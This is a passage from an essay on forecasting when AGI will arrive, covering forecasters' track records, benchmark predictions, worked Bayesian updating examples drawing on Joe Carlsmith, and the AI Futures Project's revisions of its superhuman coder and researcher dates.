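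Individual successes are also hard to weigh, because many people publish scenarios and readers remember the ones that came true. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an impressive forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the following years. A record that includes every forecast is better evidence of skill. State of AI Report (2026) keeps one, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025. Even that record is hard to interpret, because the report grades its own predictions and a 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor depending on how bold they were.

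### How far accuracy on benchmarks carries over to AGI

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Those with later timelines scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. According to Epoch AI, people can disagree about AGI but make similar benchmark forecasts because they interpret the scores differently. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues that AGI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how well high scores measure progress towards HLMI. A year of resolved benchmark questions can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expected similar results.

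In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on the long-term risk of catastrophe. This finding concerns risk, not timing, but forecasting either requires judgement about conditions that no resolved question has tested. Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. Extending a trend can predict next year's score, but it can't show which score would amount to AGI.

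When models reach a benchmark score earlier than forecast, that result alone doesn't show how far to revise an AGI date. Suppose an expert in mid-2025 expected 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 and AGI by 2050. Models passed 75% about four years early. If the expert still expects the remaining steps to take as long as before, AGI moves to 2046. If everything is going five times as fast as expected, as FrontierMath did, AGI moves to about 2030.

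Todd's rule for company leaders has the same limitation. In January 2025, the leaders expected AGI in two to five years. Todd suggests multiplying the timelines in their short-range claims by one to three. Doing so here gives a range of 2027 to 2040, which includes most of the forecasts under debate.

Revenue is the best evidence that AI has become useful sooner than forecast, at least to the customers who pay most, and has not just scored better on tests. Customers spent almost twice as much in 2025 as the AI Digest group expected, even though that group was unusually optimistic about AI. This counts against Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

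### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

A forecaster who learns something new should change their probability of AGI by an amount that depends on how expected the news was. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030 and is waiting to see whether an agent can complete most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index within a year. They think this has an 80% chance of happening if AGI will arrive before 2030 and a 30% chance if it won't.

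| | AGI before 2030 | No AGI before 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 40% |
| Agent does not succeed | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 60% |

Bayes' theorem gives the revised probability of AGI. If the agent succeeds, only the top row is still possible, and AGI makes up 16 of its 40 points, so the probability rises to 40%. If the agent fails, AGI makes up 4 of the other 60 points, so the probability falls to about 7%.

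Before the result is known, the forecaster has a 40% chance of ending up at 40% and a 60% chance of ending up at 7%. The weighted average is 16% + 4% = 20%, the same as at the start, because the two rows only divide up the original 20%. A forecaster's present probability must therefore equal the weighted average of the probabilities they might hold later.

Now suppose the same person is 90% sure that the agent will succeed and still expects to move to 40% when it does. Their expected future probability is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 7%, or about 37%, so it is inconsistent for them to say 20% today and wait for the result before updating. They can either move to 37% now or decide that a result they already expected shouldn't take them to 40%.

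The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this mistake in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that people became more worried about AI whenever a new model came out, even if they had expected models to improve. His essay is about the probability of catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to dates. He had made the mistake himself, putting the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Those estimates implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI existed. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

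Carlsmith adds that the direction of a future change can be predictable even when the average change is zero. Suppose the 20% consists of a 5% chance of AGI in 2027, 7% in 2028 and 8% in 2029. The forecaster is 95% sure that 2027 will pass without AGI. If it does, the forecast will fall by about four points, to the 15/95 (about 16%) chance of AGI in the remaining two years. The forecaster shouldn't subtract those points in advance, because there is also a 5% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 and the probability jumps to 100%.

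The rule also limits how often large changes should happen. A probability should never have more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold, because then the average future value would exceed the present one. Someone who gives AGI before 2030 a 1% chance should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. If they can easily imagine a demonstration next year that would raise it that far, they should raise the 1% now. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain that AGI will come soon.

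### What should move a date

By this standard, the more surprising new data are, the larger the revision they justify. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. If outside mathematicians confirm OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, he will have reason to revise his views a good deal, while someone who had given a 90% chance will have almost no reason to.

Correcting an error is an equally good reason to revise a forecast, even when nothing new has happened in the world. The passing of time without the milestone being reached is also an equally good reason.

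A vivid demonstration is a poor reason to revise a forecast if the forecaster expected it. Carlsmith read a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and planned a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that people live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that such a paper was very likely to appear. He thinks such reactions can still be informative, because seeing something up close can reveal what an abstract forecast left out. A forecaster who reacts strongly should check whether the demonstration contradicts an assumption behind the forecast, and leave the date unchanged if it doesn't.

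Forecasters in the AI Digest survey revised their predictions after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. The forecasters overreacted slightly, but their revised predictions were still more accurate than their earlier ones.

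Other people's revisions justify changing a forecast only if they contain information that the forecaster lacks. Otherwise the same evidence is counted twice. In the example above, success is 2.7 times as likely if AGI is coming before 2030 as if it is not, so a success raises a 20% forecast to 40%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 64%, but another report of the first result should leave it at 40%.

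A new definition can also move a forecast date even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed. Choosing a better milestone is acceptable as long as the forecaster says so and also gives an updated date for the old milestone.

### One lengthening and one shortening

Most crowd forecasts can't be tested against these criteria because participants rarely give detailed reasons. The AI Futures Project does give them, and it has revised its forecasts both earlier and later.

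In December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the superhuman coder three to five years later. It did so partly because of a surprising result from METR's trial, which found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project later acknowledged that it had overestimated how useful AI was in early 2025. The group also corrected mistakes in its model, and it compared the old and new dates for the same milestone. What it knew at the time therefore justified a later date, even though events in 2026 suggested an earlier one.

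The size of the revision is harder to defend. The group says that AI in late 2025 was about as useful as they had thought it was in early 2025, an error of less than a year. The rest of the delay came mainly from new assumptions about how AI's help speeds up research, which rested more on judgement than on evidence.

In November 2026 the group moved its dates sharply earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic. A large revision was justified because the group's own model had given such fast progress less than a 4% chance. The change of headline milestone misled nobody, since the group had already published dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). But it could have anticipated part of the revision, because Anthropic's staff had reported large gains by August. The group might have asked then how likely an outside evaluator was to confirm those gains and what it would believe after the evaluation.

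How far the dates should have moved depends on how reliable the finding is. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance to a SAR by the end of 2027, and thought METR's result had a 50% chance of appearing if a SAR would arrive by then and a 10% chance if not (all invented figures). The result would raise the 20% to 56%, close to the group's new view. But Anthropic may only have been catching up with its rivals. If there is a 25% chance that the result would have appeared for a reason like this, whether or not a SAR arrives by the end of 2027, the 50% and 10% become 62.5% and 32.5%, and the 20% rises only to about 32%. The group's six overlapping calculations can't remove this doubt. In November, a forecaster who shares it should still have moved to earlier dates, but their median for a SAR would fall after 2027.
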